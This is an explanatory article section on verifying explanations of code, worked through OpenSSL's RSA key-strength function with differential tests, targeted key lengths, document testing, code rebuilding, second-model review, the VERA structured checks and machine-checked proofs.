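Printing intermediate values can expose errors that don't show in the final result. Suppose a comment describes the code as subtracting 4.69 bits from the strength. The printed values show that the code subtracts 4.69 before dividing by ln 2, so the subtraction lowers the strength by 6.8 bits. The comment is off by 2.1 bits, but the function returns only multiples of eight, so an error of that size changes the result for only about one key length in four.

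A differential test takes slightly more work. It runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs, in this case OpenSSL's function and an independent version of NIST's formula. The formula is short in Python, where `log` means the natural logarithm:

```
from math import log

def strength(n):
    x = n * log(2)
    return (1.923 * x**(1/3) * log(x)**(2/3) - 4.69) / log(2)
```

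The result, rounded to the nearest multiple of eight, should match the function's output. A computer can compare the two at every length the formula handles, from 8 to 687,736 bits, in a few seconds.

Testing a few random lengths would miss most of the differences. In the 2018 version, only 270 of the first 100,000 lengths give a different result from the exact formula, so 20 random lengths would all agree about 95 per cent of the time. The differences lie just above the points where rounding switches to the next multiple of 8. At 1,962 bits, for example, the formula gives 108.004, which rounds to 112, but the function returns 104. It first returns 112 at 1,963 bits.

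The 2021 version also differs from the formula at about 20 lengths just below 7,680 bits and several hundred just below 15,360, because it caps the results there. An explanation that leaves out the caps cannot account for these differences.

The most demanding check is to change one line of the code and see whether the result matches the explanation. If the subtraction lowers the strength by 6.8 bits, setting the constant to zero should raise the unrounded strength of a 2,468-bit key from 119.7 to 126.5. If it lowers the strength by 4.69 bits, the new value should be only 124.4. The altered code gives 126 before rounding, which supports the first explanation. Writing the prediction down before running the code helps, because it is easy to find a reason for either number afterwards.

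### Inputs that reach the arithmetic

The choice of key length can make any of these tests useless. Most people would probably try 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 bits first, but the function looks up the results for those lengths instead of calculating them. Someone who set 4.69 to zero and tried all three would still get 112, 128 and 152, and might conclude that the constant has no effect.

Dale's own tests avoid this problem because the 2018 version uses the formula for seven of their twelve lengths. One of the seven is 2,468 bits, for which the function returns 120. Rounding down would give 112, so this result disproves the comment that the last line rounds down. The same test would not disprove other false comments. The next table shows what the 2018 version would return if each false comment were true.

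| Behaviour | 2,048 bits | 2,250 bits | 2,468 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual code | 112 | 112 | 120 |
| The last line rounds down | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| The last line rounds up | 112 | 120 | 120 |
| The code subtracts 4.69 bits | 112 | 120 | 120 |
| The code subtracts nothing | 112 | 120 | 128 |
| `log_e` holds the natural logarithm of 2 | 112 | 192 | 200 |

Testing at 2,048 bits exposes none of the false comments in the table. Testing at 2,250 bits, where the unrounded strength is 114.9, exposes all of them except the one about rounding down, which a test at 2,468 bits exposes. A test length is useful when two competing explanations give different results for it, so the tester needs at least one alternative in mind before choosing a length.

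### Document testing

Kang and colleagues automated this kind of check and called it document testing. Their program gives a model the comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs) but hides the code, so that the tests depend on the comment. The model lists the claims it can test and writes three tests for each. The program then runs the tests and calculates a score:

score = tests passed − w × tests failed

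The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which determines how much each piece of evidence should change the odds that the comment is accurate. The weight w, set to 100 in the main experiments, controls how much more a failure counts than a pass. Failures should have a high weight because one false statement makes the whole comment inaccurate.

In one successful case, a comment described a method as returning null, a marker for "no value", if it does not recognise a column's name. The generated test looked up a column called `UnknownCol`, and the method raised an error instead. A failed test like this shows a developer exactly which statement is false.

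The method was only moderately accurate. GPT-3 wrote the tests for 141 of its own comments. The score would rank an accurate comment above an inaccurate one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One cut-off removed 46 per cent of the inaccurate comments and kept 72 per cent of the accurate ones. If a third of a batch were inaccurate, 27 per cent of the comments that passed would still be inaccurate, and more than half of the rejected ones would be accurate. These results leave out comments that misstate the developers' intentions or mention methods that do not exist, because running the code rarely exposes those errors.

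Some accurate comments failed their tests for reasons unrelated to the code. One group of tests tried to read a missing file. In another case, the comment only warned that a method might be removed in a future version, but the model wrote a test that assumed the method had already stopped working.

A model might well test a comment about the formula in OpenSSL's function at 2,048 bits. The function would return the expected 112 without using the formula, so the comment would pass even if it were wrong. At less familiar lengths, the model would have to calculate the expected result itself, and an arithmetic mistake could make it reject an accurate comment. Letting it run the Python version of the formula would avoid that problem.

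*CASCADE* (2026) also generates tests from documentation. If a test does not compile, the tool sends the compiler's errors back to the model for repair, whereas Kang and colleagues ignored such tests. If every test passes, the tool sensibly reports only that it found too little evidence of an inconsistency.

*METAMON* (2025) compares documentation with behaviour recorded in regression tests, which developers use to notice when a program's behaviour changes. These tests can record the code's mistakes as expected behaviour. That is a drawback for finding bugs but not for checking an explanation, which should describe the code as it is. The tests cover only the inputs that a person or program chose, so a set with only common key lengths would not test OpenSSL's formula.

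### Rebuilding the code from the explanation

A stricter test is to give the explanation, without the code, to another person or to a model in a new session, and ask for a program that does what the explanation describes. A differential test then compares the rebuilt function with the original. If their outputs differ, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or whoever rebuilt the function made a mistake.

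Rebuilding the function from the explanation alone can reveal omissions that a line-by-line check would miss. For example, the statement "the result is a multiple of eight" is true, but whoever rebuilds the function has to guess which way to round. If the explanation leaves out the lookup and the caps, the rebuilt function will give a different result from the 2021 version at 7,680 bits.

When a model rebuilds the function from an explanation, a match with the original code is weaker evidence that the explanation is accurate, because the model may fill gaps correctly with NIST's formula or OpenSSL's code from its training data. One remedy is to change the code before asking for an explanation, for instance by replacing the constant 4.69 with 5.69 and giving it a neutral name. If 4.69 then appears in the explanation or the rebuilt function, a model has taken the constant from its training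 data instead of its input.

Matching outputs also can't confirm how the original code computes its results. A rebuilt function that follows NIST's formula literally, with two separate powers, would return almost the same numbers as OpenSSL's code, which takes a single cube root, so a false comment that the code raises the logarithm to the power two-thirds would pass this check.

No published study seems to have measured how well rebuilding exposes false explanations. The closest evidence comes from work on choosing a correct program from several that a model has written. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's tests and specifications can repeat the mistakes in its programs. On one task, GPT-4o wrote a correct program about 7 per cent of the time and made its most common mistake 23 per cent of the time,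 so choosing the most popular answer would select a wrong one. Another task required selecting at least as many black balls as white ones, but the model's program always selected equal numbers. A check that a model wrote independently contained the same mistake, so the program passed.

Dai and colleagues address this by posing a second problem that probably needs a different algorithm but whose correct answer must be consistent with the answer to the first. They often use the inverse problem of finding an input that would produce a given output. Their method raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16 per cent compared with earlier approaches such as generated tests.

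For OpenSSL's function, an inverse question would be "What is the shortest RSA key that the function rates at 112 bits?" The answer is 1,963 bits. Someone who believed that the last line rounds down would answer 2,048, because the lookup returns 112 for that length and the formula gives less than 112 for every shorter one. The wrong answer looks convincing because 2,048 is a familiar key length, but running the function on a 2,000-bit modulus disproves it.

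### A second model as reviewer

A second model's opinion of an explanation is less reliable than any of these tests. Hu and colleagues had six models judge whether the same 1,468 functions were vulnerable. All six wrongly called 103 safe functions vulnerable and missed the same 37 vulnerabilities.

Some of that agreement could be coincidence. If about half of the functions were safe, the 103 make up 14 per cent of the safe ones. Six independent models that each flagged 70 per cent of safe functions would all flag about 12 per cent of them by chance. Whatever the cause, asking all six models about one of those 103 functions would have produced the same wrong answer each time.

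Reviewing models can also overlook a contradiction. In an analysis of some Linux code, Claude Sonnet 5 recorded that a pointer was null and that the program used it in the next step, then marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. A reviewing model called the analysis correct. These models can also invent errors. GPT-4.1 rejected a sound analysis because of a step that appeared in neither the analysis nor the code.

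A second model is probably more useful if it never sees the first model's explanation and has to answer a question that the user can check by running the code. For example, the user can ask what the function returns for a 2,250-bit key and compare the answer with the actual output, whereas asking whether the explanation is correct encourages the model to agree.

### Structured explanations

Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that checks explanations without relying mainly on another model's assessment. The model under test fills in a four-part record of the relevant variables and operations, the changes of state along each path through the code, the type of flaw and the final verdict. VERA then makes eight checks, six of which rely mainly on ordinary software to compare parts of the record with the source code and with each other.

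In the `cache_remove` example, the software would detect that the record omits the lines that actually release memory. It would also reject the claim that `cache_remove` releases the entry, because nothing in the code supports that claim. A language model makes the other two checks, which look for unsupported assumptions and for pointers that refer to the same memory.

Hu and colleagues tested VERA by inserting known errors into records and checking whether it found them. Three of the software checks caught every inserted error and raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases. One of these three covers changes of state, such as a program releasing memory. GPT-4.1, given the same records and asked about the same eight kinds of error, caught at most half of the state-change errors. A model from the French company Mistral caught all of them but raised more false alarms on some of the other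 checks, up to 26 per cent.

Omitted steps were harder to catch. In the detailed results, VERA caught 59 to 71 per cent of them, although the text gives 91.5 per cent. Another check looks for unsupported assumptions, such as "NIST derived 4.69 from the number field sieve". With two of the three models that performed it, this check caught only 20 to 55 per cent of the inserted errors.

Hu and colleagues report that reviewing models missed 87 per cent of the cases in which VERA found an error. This is the study's most prominent result, but it needs some caution because the reviewers apparently read free-form explanations, while VERA read structured records that the same models had produced separately. Some errors may have occurred only in the records, such as a verdict that conflicted with another entry in the same record.

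VERA handles five kinds of memory and resource errors in C and C++, so it would have almost nothing to check in OpenSSL's strength function. The same approach could work for arithmetic. For a 2,468-bit key, a model could list the number stored at each line and the quantity it represents. A short script could then compare the list with the values the code prints. If the model treated `icbrt64` as returning a plain cube root, its list would contain 2,918 where the code stores 11,952,128.

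### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. In a machine-checked proof, a person or model states a property of the code in a formal language and writes a proof of it, and software called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

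Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started with fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that the programs in these tests cannot crash, within limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 MB and a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor.

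The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Similar work has begun on x86 processors, which most servers use instead of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that Zellic and V12 believe is the first published one to cover a complete run of a particular kind of x86 Linux program.

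A proof that a program cannot crash is little evidence that an explanation of it is right. OpenSSL's function would round down without the `+ 4` in its last line, but it would still never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about logic bugs in general, which rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published specification. An equivalent proof for OpenSSL would establish that the function returns the result of NIST's formula, rounded to the nearest multiple of eight, apart from a list of exceptions. A proof is hardly necessary for this function, because its only input is a whole number and only 687,729 values reach the formula or the lookup. A complete differential test would show whether the compiled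 program being tested behaves this way.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these is now the hard part. If a language model took its specification from Dale's comment with the missing bracket, using the reading that gives 101.5 bits for a 1,024-bit key, it would be unable to prove that the code matched. That failure would at least reveal a conflict. If it derived the specification from the code instead, the proof would succeed, but it would show only that the code agrees with a description of itself.

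Formal verification can find errors that a model misses when reading code. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

### What running the code cannot settle

Running the function can show that its results match a formula, but not that the formula comes from the right standard. The 2021 version mixes NIST's table and formula, so neither alone describes it. Someone who has to comply with a particular rule needs to find out which publication and revision it refers to, then compare that revision's text with the code.

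Running the function also cannot show whether a key is strong enough today. It returned 112 for a 2,048-bit key both before and after Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026. Deciding whether 112 bits is adequate requires current research on attacks.

### A procedure for non-specialists

Someone with little knowledge of cryptography can still check much of an explanation:

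1. Find out which library and version the system uses, and give the model that version's whole source file, including the constants and comments.
2. Ask the model to rewrite its explanation as claims with an input and an expected result. Have it list separately any claims that running the code cannot test.
3. Decode the constants with a calculator.
4. Look for lines that return a result early, and choose inputs that get past them. For OpenSSL's function, 2,250 and 2,468 bits are a good start.
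5. Write down the expected results, then run the function. A model can write the test program, but the results must come from running it.
6. In a copy of the code, change the line that matters most and check whether the explanation predicts the new result.
7. Look up every claim about a standard in the standard itself. If it gives no reason for a constant, treat the reason as unknown.

If one claim fails, the others deserve a closer look.

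These steps are usually enough for someone who only wants to understand the code. A cryptographer's advice is worth getting before changing code that other people rely on, setting a minimum key length or choosing a key for data that must stay secret beyond 2030. The same applies if the code and the standard disagree, or if the answer depends on whether a new attack works. The cryptographer will need the exact version of the code, the test results and a list of the claims that running the code could not settle.
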